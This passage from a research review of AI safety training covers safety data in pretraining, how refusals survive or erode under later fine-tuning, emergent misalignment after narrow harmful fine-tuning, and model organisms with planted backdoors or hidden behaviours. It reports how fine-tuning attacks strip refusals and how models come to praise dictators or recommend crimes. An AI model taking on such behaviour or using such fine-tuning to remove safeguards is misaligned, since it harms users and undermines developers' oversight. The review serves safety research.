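| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing documents about AI. The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the model did more than memorise answers to particular scenarios. However, both sets of scenarios use the same two-choice format, which all the models were trained on in midtraining. The test measures which action a model predicts for an AI assistant, and a 6.9B model can't do much as an agent, so the test gives little information about behaviour in real tasks.

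All the models then received the same instruction tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 points before this tuning to 25 after it. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, so bad examples in pretraining don't reliably produce a worse assistant.

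Tice and colleagues report that the benefit persisted through further fine-tuning on harmless tasks. But the method did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. It also lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four points, though the team could afford only one pretraining run per condition and can't say how much of the drop is due to chance.

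The documents also worked when the team added them only in the final 1B tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The resulting model was trained on about a tenth as many of these documents as the model that received them throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments with the same method on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI inserted the documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning because earlier work had not tested whether the effect scales to frontier models or persists through training on reasoning.

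### When the safety text starts

Two other studies varied when safety data was introduced during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7B-parameter models on 600B tokens, or about 350 tokens per parameter. Three runs began adding safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens and used only text rated as safe before that. A fourth run used only text rated as safe throughout. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

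With ordinary sampling, the models that started safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the start at 20% did best. SafeBeam is a decoding method that discards continuations when the model predicts a special tag for harmful text. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the safest replies on the standard tests, perhaps because the model had trained with the tag for longer. But SafeBeam worked better with the later starts against prompts optimised to break the model.

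A model that starts safety training earlier also sees more safety data, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. But if only the amount of data mattered, starting at 0% should have done best on every test, and it didn't. The experiment also doesn't show when to start in a longer run. The 20% start came after 120B tokens, and the equivalent in a 6T-token run could be 120B tokens if the model only needs some basic competence first, or 1.2T if the share of the run matters.

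In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of safety data. They wrote a list of values for an assistant, called a constitution, and had a language model comment on pretraining documents in the first person as an assistant with those values. These comments, called reflections, average 53 tokens. The team inserted them into about 10% of the documents, which included all those rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. This added about 0.55% to the training data.

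The 1.7B models were pretrained on 100B tokens and the 3B models on 500B, or about 59 and 167 tokens per parameter. One version was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining. The reflections and the post-training were the same for both.

The better time to add reflections depended on the outcome measured. The 3B model with reflections throughout chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining version, which did no better than a model without reflections. The midtraining version did as well or slightly better on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

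The advantage in dilemmas was only about 4 points at the smaller scale. Its growth with scale is encouraging for longer runs, but the larger model had almost twice as many parameters and nearly three times as many tokens per parameter, so the growth could come from either. The advantage appeared only when the team rewrote the post-training instruction data in the same voice as the reflections, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

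These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that documents added late in the run worked almost as well as early ones. This may be because their synthetic documents describe scenarios very like the test, whereas the reflections never mention the dilemmas. Brief training late in the run may be enough to teach a model what AIs do in familiar situations, but the model may need practice across many kinds of text to apply a value in unfamiliar ones. Nobody has tested this by giving both kinds of data to the same model.

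### How the protection holds up under fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of direct harmful requests from one benchmark rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and training on reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Choices in the moral dilemmas also got worse, but the models trained on reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data kept the success rate of harmful requests at about 2% for every model, so this small amount of replay preserved refusals better than any choice about pretraining did.

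In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler kind of reflection. They pretrained a 1.7B model on 100B tokens, again about 59 per parameter, and inserted a verdict from a small classifier after every passage of up to about 100 words. The verdict was "safe" or "unsafe", with the type of harm added if unsafe. The document ended after an "unsafe" verdict, which taught the model to stop there. The instruction data had the same format, so the finished model checked its own replies as it wrote them.

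To see what pretraining contributed, the researchers trained another model that practised giving verdicts only in post-training. It caught 80% of unsafe replies, compared with 91% for the model that had practised in pretraining too. Both models kept checking their replies after fine-tuning on mathematics, but the model without pretraining practice soon stopped when fine-tuned on harmful examples. The full method also gave the lowest attack success rate at four model sizes from 135M to 4B parameters. The gap in recognising unsafe text narrowed in the larger models, so they may need the pretraining practice less.

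Most of this robustness depended on measures taken by the company that hosts the model. In the main test, attackers could fine-tune only through the company's service. The company mixed about 30 of its own examples into their data and changed the prompt format so that every reply began with a verdict. With both measures, attacks succeeded 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune without these measures, so the method would offer little protection for an open model.

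Filtering dangerous biology text held up much better in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but their aim was to keep the model ignorant. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to show why filtering is harder when the facts are useful. They trained 135M models on 2.5B tokens, close to compute-optimal. When they removed every text naming a drug that could cause a given injury but kept texts on each drug's side effects, the model could still infer the drug from the injury. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time after fine-tuning. Removing the side effects as well brought attack success close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from 73% to 54%. When they added verdicts instead, attacks succeeded 2% of the time and accuracy was 75%.

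### What the model read last

Lu and colleagues tested a much smaller intervention, changing only the last 500M tokens before instruction tuning. They took the OLMo-2-1B checkpoint at 49B tokens and trained six copies of it, each on a different kind of text: two sorts of web page, documents about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then got the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

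After instruction tuning, the two copies looked almost the same. The copy trained with safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests, and the copy trained with ordinary web text refused 89.5%. They differed by about a point on instruction following and general ability. The team then trained both further on goals unrelated to safety.

| Further training | Refusals lost with web text last (points) | Refusals lost with safety text last (points) |
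|---|---|---|
| DPO on general quality | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on general quality, with Pythia 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The two copies reached 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on greatest common divisors, and their weights moved about equally far in one run of DPO. The copy with safety text therefore did not keep its refusals by learning less.

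Protection depended on the kind of text. Mathematics and the second sort of web page gave none, and the educational material helped on some tests. The documents about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety text probably did not work by teaching the model to copy the wording of refusals. It may matter more that the safety text works through harmful requests and the problems with possible answers, but the team looked for a mechanism inside the model and found nothing clear.

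To test whether order matters, they trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, 500M tokens of each, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three benchmarks, DPO lowered the refusal rate by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. So 500M tokens of web text after the safety text were enough to remove the protection against DPO.

The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were. The copy with safety text had kept a general readiness to refuse rather than good judgement about harm.

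Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar hidden difference outside safety. They pretrained 135M-parameter models on about 10B tokens, or 74 per parameter, and in some runs included up to one full pass of a music dataset. They then trained every model on the music data until it stopped improving, at which point all the models were almost equally good at it. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models pretrained with music data forgot less of it. When the total amount of music data was fixed, saving all of it for post-training gave the best immediate score, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best retention.

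This doesn't contradict the result on order, because the two experiments placed their data differently. Feng and colleagues spread the music data through the whole run and then trained on the same data again. Lu and colleagues put their early safety text in one block, with only web text between it and instruction tuning. Together, the experiments suggest that a developer can't judge how durable a behaviour is by testing it straight after post-training.

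### A run ten or a hundred times longer

Training the models of Tice and colleagues on ten times as many tokens would bring them to 800 tokens per parameter, and a hundred times as many would bring them to 8,000. The effect of the added documents would depend on whether the developer increased their number in proportion. The table shows how much added text is needed to keep the same share in a 15T-token run like Llama-3-8B's.

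| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Added text | Same share of 15T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | 550B | 80 | 5.5B | 150B |
| Minder and colleagues | 3B | 500B | 167 | 2.7B | 81B |
| Lu and colleagues, at 49B tokens | 1.5B | 49B | 33 | 0.5B | 150B |

A developer can keep the share constant by writing more text or repeating existing text. Reflections are easy to scale because the model can comment on each new document. The closest evidence for a constant share comes from Minder and colleagues, who found an advantage in moral dilemmas that grew as tokens per parameter rose threefold, though model size also changed.

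Repeating a small dataset too many times during pretraining can cause overfitting. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) mixed specialised datasets into the pretraining of a 1B model, with most runs lasting 200B tokens, or 200 tokens per parameter. For a music dataset of 300M tokens, the best share of the training mix was 10% in runs under about 30B tokens, 5% in longer runs and 2% beyond about 240B. The larger shares lost their advantage because the model saw the same text too many times. The safety text of Lu and colleagues has only 219M unique tokens, so filling 1% of a 15T-token run with it would take nearly 700 passes.

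With a smaller dataset of 30M tokens, Baek and colleagues got better results by making it 1% of the last 20B training tokens than by mixing it in from the start. They attribute the weaker result to excessive repetition. But one of the mixtures used from the start had only a 0.1% share, which repeats the data about seven times, the same as the late mixture, so the difference must partly reflect when the model saw the data. The dataset was music, but safety datasets are often about that small.

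A fixed amount of safety text is likely to be diluted as the run grows. Tice and colleagues ask whether a fixed amount might still be enough, as Souly and colleagues had found for backdoors. The backdoor result gives little reason to expect this, because AI, unlike a backdoor's trigger, comes up often in ordinary text. In a 550B-token run, the documents about AI that Tice and colleagues' filter flagged made up about 50B tokens, nine times as much as the synthetic documents. A 15T-token run with the same share of these documents would contain about 1.4T tokens of them, roughly 250 times as much as the fixed amount of synthetic text.

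Lu and colleagues provide the only direct measurement over a long range. They repeated the experiment from later checkpoints with the same 500M-token window:

| Starting checkpoint | Tokens per parameter | Window as a share of earlier training | Refusals saved by safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B tokens | 33 | 1% | 9.1 |
| 504B tokens | about 340 | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 4T tokens | about 2,700 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

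The researchers conclude that the window's relative size determines the effect. To check this, they returned to the 49B checkpoint and shortened the window. The protection was still clear with 50M tokens (0.1% of training tokens) but almost disappeared with 5M.

The relative size of the dose can't be the whole explanation, though. The 3.0-point effect at 504B tokens could be zero, since it varies by 4.5 points between repeats, while the same share gave a clear effect at 49B. By 4T tokens, the model trained with ordinary web text kept so many of its refusals through DPO that there was little loss to prevent. Tice and colleagues also got a large effect from 500M synthetic tokens at the end of a 550B-token run, a share of about 0.1%. They measured the model's choices rather than how many refusals it loses, so a dose too small to affect one may be enough to affect the other.

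A simple theory gives one reason to expect less dilution in long runs. Feng and colleagues extended the linear network analysed by Springer and colleagues. This network learns features from largest to smallest. If a feature useful only for the specialised data has size β and that data makes up a share α of pretraining, the network learns the feature as if its size were αβ. With β = 40, a 1% share gives 0.4 and a 0.1% share gives 0.04. A short run might end before the network learns a feature of size 0.04, while a longer run might learn it. Longer training could therefore partly make up for a smaller share if the data keeps appearing, but it would not help an early block of safety text that nothing later reinforces.

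A block of safety data that ends partway through pretraining is the most exposed to dilution, but the studies with long runs don't cover it. The models that Sam and Minder trained from the first token kept receiving safety data until the end. Safety text stopped early only in the order experiment, where the protection was gone after another 500M tokens, or a third of a token per parameter.

The timing of safety text doesn't clearly matter more than the total length of pretraining. In OLMo-2-1B, putting the safety text last instead of first kept the refusal rate about 15 points higher. Refusal rates after DPO differed more between the 49B-token and 4T-token checkpoints, by about 28 points, though greater capability may explain part of that gap. For choices in moral dilemmas, timing made a 19-point difference in the 3B model, but nobody has yet varied training length at a fixed model size.

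## Emergent misalignment in small and large models

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with hidden security flaws. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

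Researchers have since looked for emergent misalignment in models from 0.5B to 671B parameters, so it is a good test of whether a well-known safety finding depends on the model. The measured rate does depend on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

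Emergent misalignment is also different from losing refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Their model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for one trained on secure code. Evidence about how long refusals last therefore can't replace evidence about emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code in twelve open models

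Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models, from 4B to 671B parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, going through 5,400 examples once in 43 steps. Each copy then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can undo some safety training, they measured how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored than the one trained on secure code. They ran the experiment twice with different random seeds.

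The table lists nine of the models. The ratios of tokens to total parameters are estimated from the developers' token counts for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Drop in alignment score, run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | about 22 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | about 22 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | about 150 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
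| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | about 210 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | about 210 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | about 1,200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | about 1,200 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | about 1,900 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | about 9,000 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant drop in both runs. Three others (Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base) did so in one run. Across all 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, using an estimated size of 200B for GPT-4o.

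That correlation is weak evidence that size is the cause. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models alone, or differences between model families, could produce it. The correlation also depends on counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37B parameters for each token, fewer than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which showed no effect. Post-training also seems to matter, since the base and finished versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the same size but gave different results.

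### Excess fine-tuning and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein use "overtrained" in their paper's title to mean excess fine-tuning on insecure code, not long pretraining. They did not vary the length of pretraining.

They saved a checkpoint about every five steps and looked for the last safe one, where the insecure copy was not significantly more misaligned than the secure copy. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 with almost no misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. Across the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept an average of 93% of task performance. Five of the seven kept at least 90%, and the other two kept 75% and 87%.

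OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to intermediate checkpoints, so the learning rate for GPT-4o was cut to 3% of its default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment between the copies fine-tuned on insecure and secure code shrank by 76.5%.

Early stopping has two limits. A difference may exist even if it is not statistically significant, and a developer can find the safe checkpoint only by testing for the right kind of misbehaviour.

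The timing also complicates the comparison between models. Every model was fine-tuned for 43 steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning the task by step 8, whereas Llama-3.1-70B was at 87% by step 28. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore had much more fine-tuning after it had learned the task. Large models may look more susceptible partly because they learn the task sooner, and some of the models that appear immune might become misaligned with more steps.

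Excess fine-tuning does not explain every case. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, including the 4B model. Misalignment appeared after about 39% of the progress on average, and no checkpoint kept 90% of task performance without misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found a similar pattern, mainly in 32B Qwen models. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the fine-tuning loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules tested on risky financial advice gave a model that had learned the advice equally well and was clearly better aligned. With data like this, stopping early mostly means that the model learns less of the task.

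### Why bad advice works on smaller models

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5B parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein, using insecure code, found it consistently only in models above 200B parameters. The two teams used different training data and measures, which may explain the discrepancy.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes Turner's setup, which uses bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, all written by language models. It also uses cleaned-up versions of older datasets. The test is the usual set of eight open-ended questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The result is the percentage of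 a single model's answers that are misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein instead compared a model's average scores with those of a matching model trained on harmless data, and they required a significant difference in both runs.

The training data probably explains most of the disagreement, since Schreiber and Goldstein's small models became misaligned when trained on medical advice instead. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, also found severe misalignment in smaller open models trained on dangerous medical advice.

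Insecure code, by contrast, has little effect on smaller models by several measures. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on each version of the code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, so the original difference between the two disappeared or even reversed.

Bad advice is also closer to the test questions, several of which ask for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

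How far misalignment spreads depends more on the task than on the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7B to 14B parameters on bad answers for one topic and task, such as medical tutoring. Misalignment spread readily to tutoring on other topics, but less to other tasks, such as summarising. A 0.5B model trained on bad advice may therefore give bad advice on many subjects, yet be unable to generalise from flawed code to hostile opinions.

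### Eight models with the same training and tests

To make such results comparable, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models from 4B to 70B parameters on 13 datasets with one recipe. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. Their score for each kind is

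Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 55% and a rise from 60% to 80% both score 0.5, because each covers half the remaining distance to 100%.

They found no clear relationship with model size. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average score, 0.565, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, which may account for part of that score. Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Qwen3-32B 0.197, while Gemma 3 scored about 0.22 at both 4B and 12B. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-highest score, 0.306, although its instruction-tuned version had shown no effect from insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. The largest model had 70B parameters, so these results don't rule out a threshold above 200B.

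Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.001, but this may be due to the fine-tuning method rather than the model being safer. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers they added no weights to the part that combines information across tokens.

The usual eight questions also missed some of the changes. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 misaligned answers on these questions, but their discrimination score on the longer test was 0.18. A null result on a small model can therefore be due to the choice of questions as well as to the model.

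### Response length and other details of the data

Rao and colleagues examined how easily a model moves in and out of misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, which seemed to suggest that a little good data could make a model resistant to further misalignment.

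The team then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with similar lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, so the length difference casts more doubt on the apparent recovery and resistance than on the original finding. Rebound experiments also alternate safe and unsafe replies, so they could have the same problem if one set is longer.

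Experiments on emergent misalignment need a control model fine-tuned on good answers. Without one, researchers can mistake the general damage from fine-tuning for an effect of bad data. OpenAI found that training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow domains caused emergent misalignment and that training on correct answers did not. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site, even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

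### What pretraining might contribute

None of these comparisons can show whether overtrained models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. In the table of Schreiber and Goldstein's results, tokens per parameter fall as model size rises, so the figures are equally consistent with size promoting emergent misalignment and with long pretraining protecting against it. The families also differ in pretraining data and post-training. Comparing models within one family removes some of those differences, but size and tokens per parameter still vary together, as they do in Pythia.

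Askin and colleagues avoided these problems by pretraining small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt contains a sequence of symbols that stand for steps and names a task with two valid answers. One task, for example, accepts either the last step or the first. They simply labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", so the experiment tests how a learned preference spreads, not how models understand harm.

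They pretrained four models on data in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples had the misaligned answer. They then trained each model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and finally fine-tuned it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

| Fine-tuned task | 32.5% misaligned in pretraining | 100% misaligned in pretraining |
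|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18% | 15–18% |
| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% |

For the hardest task, the spread also grew relative to the misalignment on the fine-tuned task, from 20% to 37%, so stronger learning of that task does not explain the whole increase. This suggests that bad examples in pretraining can make later misalignment spread further even after alignment training has hidden them. But the evidence comes from one model at each share, and the easiest task showed no such trend. In natural language, none of the changes Tice and colleagues made to pretraining data gave consistent protection.

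The experiment varied the share of bad examples, not the length of pretraining. Every model trained for 15,000 steps on about 246M tokens, or only two or three tokens per parameter. A longer run with the same mixture would include more bad examples and give the model more time to learn each task. In a related experiment, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more widely from tasks the aligned model had learned well. Longer pretraining might therefore broaden the spread, but this is an inference from six artificial tasks.

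For each question, Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless a model's answers were after pretraining with how harmless they were after instruction tuning and narrow fine-tuning. The correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. The models' internal activations on the questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of it. Pretraining seems to influence which questions a model answers harmfully, but the study did not compare different pretraining lengths.

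One proposed explanation is that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already represents. Nadaf identified internal directions that distinguish reckless from careful speakers in the 14B model. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so they may not be specific to broad misalignment. Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation and report that no general direction for misalignment transfers between different misaligned models.

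If the persona explanation is right, the necessary representation develops very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. At each one, they had the model continue stories about an evil character and a harmless one, then subtracted its average activations for the harmless character from those for the evil one. Adding this difference to the model's activations made its answers more evil, and the effect levelled off by about 12B tokens of pretraining, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Differences computed from early checkpoints also made the finished chat model's answers more evil, although the difference continued to change during pretraining.

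A compute-optimal research model could therefore already have the representation this explanation requires. But the researchers added the direction by hand, so they did not test how easily narrow fine-tuning would strengthen it at each checkpoint.

No published study appears to have induced emergent misalignment at successive pretraining checkpoints of one model. Lu and colleagues used most of the necessary design when they gave OLMo-2-1B the same post-training after 49B and 4T tokens of pretraining. A test could then fine-tune each model on bad advice in a narrow domain, fine-tune a copy on good advice of the same length as a control, and stop training each model at the same score on the narrow task. It would also need to anneal the learning rate the same way for both checkpoints before post-training. Bad advice would be better than insecure code, which might have no measurable effect on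 a 1B model at either checkpoint.

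## How to judge whether a safety result carries over

No developer will pretrain a frontier model twice, with and without extra safety text, just to measure the text's effect. Researchers instead run a cheaper experiment and assume that its result carries over to the frontier model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework adapted from the social sciences to work out what each kind of cheaper experiment assumes.

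### Each effect belongs to a training recipe

A training recipe, written ψ, is everything the developer controls, including the architecture, data, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of tokens. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, and an outcome y is whatever the researchers measure. The effect of the treatment is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ means no change and E is the average over random variation between runs.

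The effect of a safety treatment depends on the training recipe, ψ. For example, Lu and colleagues' safety text clearly protected OLMo-2-1B's refusals after 49B tokens of pretraining but hardly at all after 4T. Both tests used the same treatment and measured the same outcome, but the recipes differed. Most safety papers have only one pretraining length. Testing whether length matters requires at least four models, with and without the treatment at each of two lengths.

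König and colleagues separate four ways in which an estimated effect can mislead. The table pairs each with an example from earlier experiments.

| Validity | Question | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Would a repeat give about the same number? | Tice and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run per condition |
| Internal | Did the treatment cause the difference? | Later TinyLlama checkpoints had more tokens but also a lower learning rate |
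| External | Does the effect hold for another recipe? | The same safety text helped at 49B tokens and barely at 4T |
| Construct | Are the treatment and outcome the ones in question? | Many unlearning studies remove facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, not pretraining |

### Small models, public models and fine-tuning

Experiments on a smaller or briefly trained model usually have strong statistical and internal validity, because researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. Their external validity is weaker, and more experiments at the same small scale can't fix that, so someone has to check the result at a larger scale.

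For pretraining loss, such checks often succeed. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But scaling laws can fail when the pretraining data changes, and conclusions about which data is best can flip when other settings change. König and colleagues also note that a claimed scaling law is itself a claim of external validity. The finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough is one such claim, and Souly and colleagues tested it only up to 40 tokens per parameter.

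Comparisons of public models use real models at full scale, but developers didn't assign training lengths at random, so other differences between the models may account for the results. Newer open models tend to have more tokens per parameter, but their developers have also had longer to improve safety training, and either could explain more durable refusals. Similarly, newer model families need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, which could be due to better architectures or to training data that developers have tuned towards the benchmarks.

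Researchers can adjust for a difference between models only if developers disclose it. They also need models at every value they want to compare, a condition called positivity. No dense 405B model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter appears to exist, so researchers would have to extrapolate from public models to estimate how one would behave.

Using fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining mainly threatens construct validity. Many privacy studies fine-tune a model on private text for several passes, then test whether an attacker can extract the text or detect that it was in the training data. In pretraining, a model typically sees such text only once and often forgets it if it appeared early. König and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning studies overestimate privacy leakage, which could lead developers to sacrifice performance for protection they don't need.

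In Chew and colleagues' models, fine-tuned facts faded faster than pretrained ones. An unlearning experiment that teaches facts by fine-tuning instead of pretraining could therefore understate how hard they are to remove, while also exaggerating how easily they leak.

### How realistic modified research models are

Safety researchers often deliberately give a model an unwanted behaviour, such as a backdoor or a hidden loyalty, and call the result a model organism. *Three types of model organism* sorts these models by whether they are built to make a safety method's task as hard as possible, to show that a failure can arise in realistic training, or to provide an example of the behaviour to study. A model built to make the task hard doesn't need a realistic origin, but realism matters more when researchers use a model to predict how deployed models will behave.

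Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) divides realism into whether plausible training would produce the behaviour and whether the model otherwise resembles one a company might deploy. Many of the public research models it tested kept most of their MMLU score but followed instructions less well than the models they came from. One group of 14B models, trained on documents about a fictional AI system, mentioned that system or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour. A commenter objected that models trained to have odd characters should be expected to follow instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviour was too visible to test auditing methods well.

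How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 models from two 1B base models, using seven training methods, and tested tools that look for the behaviour in a model's activations. Success depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour, the base model and how they generated the data. Much of the variation remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Mixing the behaviour into the model's normal preference training often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Models built on the same base share all of their pretraining, so a result can fail to carry over even between models with the same number of tokens per parameter.

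In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that the model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has reasoning and activations that look like the base model's. None of the 11 earlier papers they list fully reported chat quality. They also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next tokens. The lens worked better on models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76), so damage from training may have made the tool look worse than it is.

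The direction varied in their own 8B models with planted medical biases. A similar tool found more signs of racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but fewer signs of gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. Researchers therefore can't correct for an unrealistic model by discounting its results by a standard amount.

Behaviour that looks secure straight after training can also disappear during later, harmless training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then applied alignment fine-tuning. They released one Qwen3-32B model trained this way and one that had only the fine-tuning. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained both further on ordinary instructions with Qwen3-32B's own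 answers. Scores on a science benchmark recovered, but misbehaviour in fictional scenarios rose back towards the original model's level. At the worst point, the model with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the other had lost 39%.

Each of those figures comes from a single run. Qwen3-32B was trained on about 1,100 tokens per parameter, so the experiment shows that alignment training can be fragile in a heavily overtrained model. However, the experiment has no briefly trained model for comparison.

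### Methods tried on research and production models

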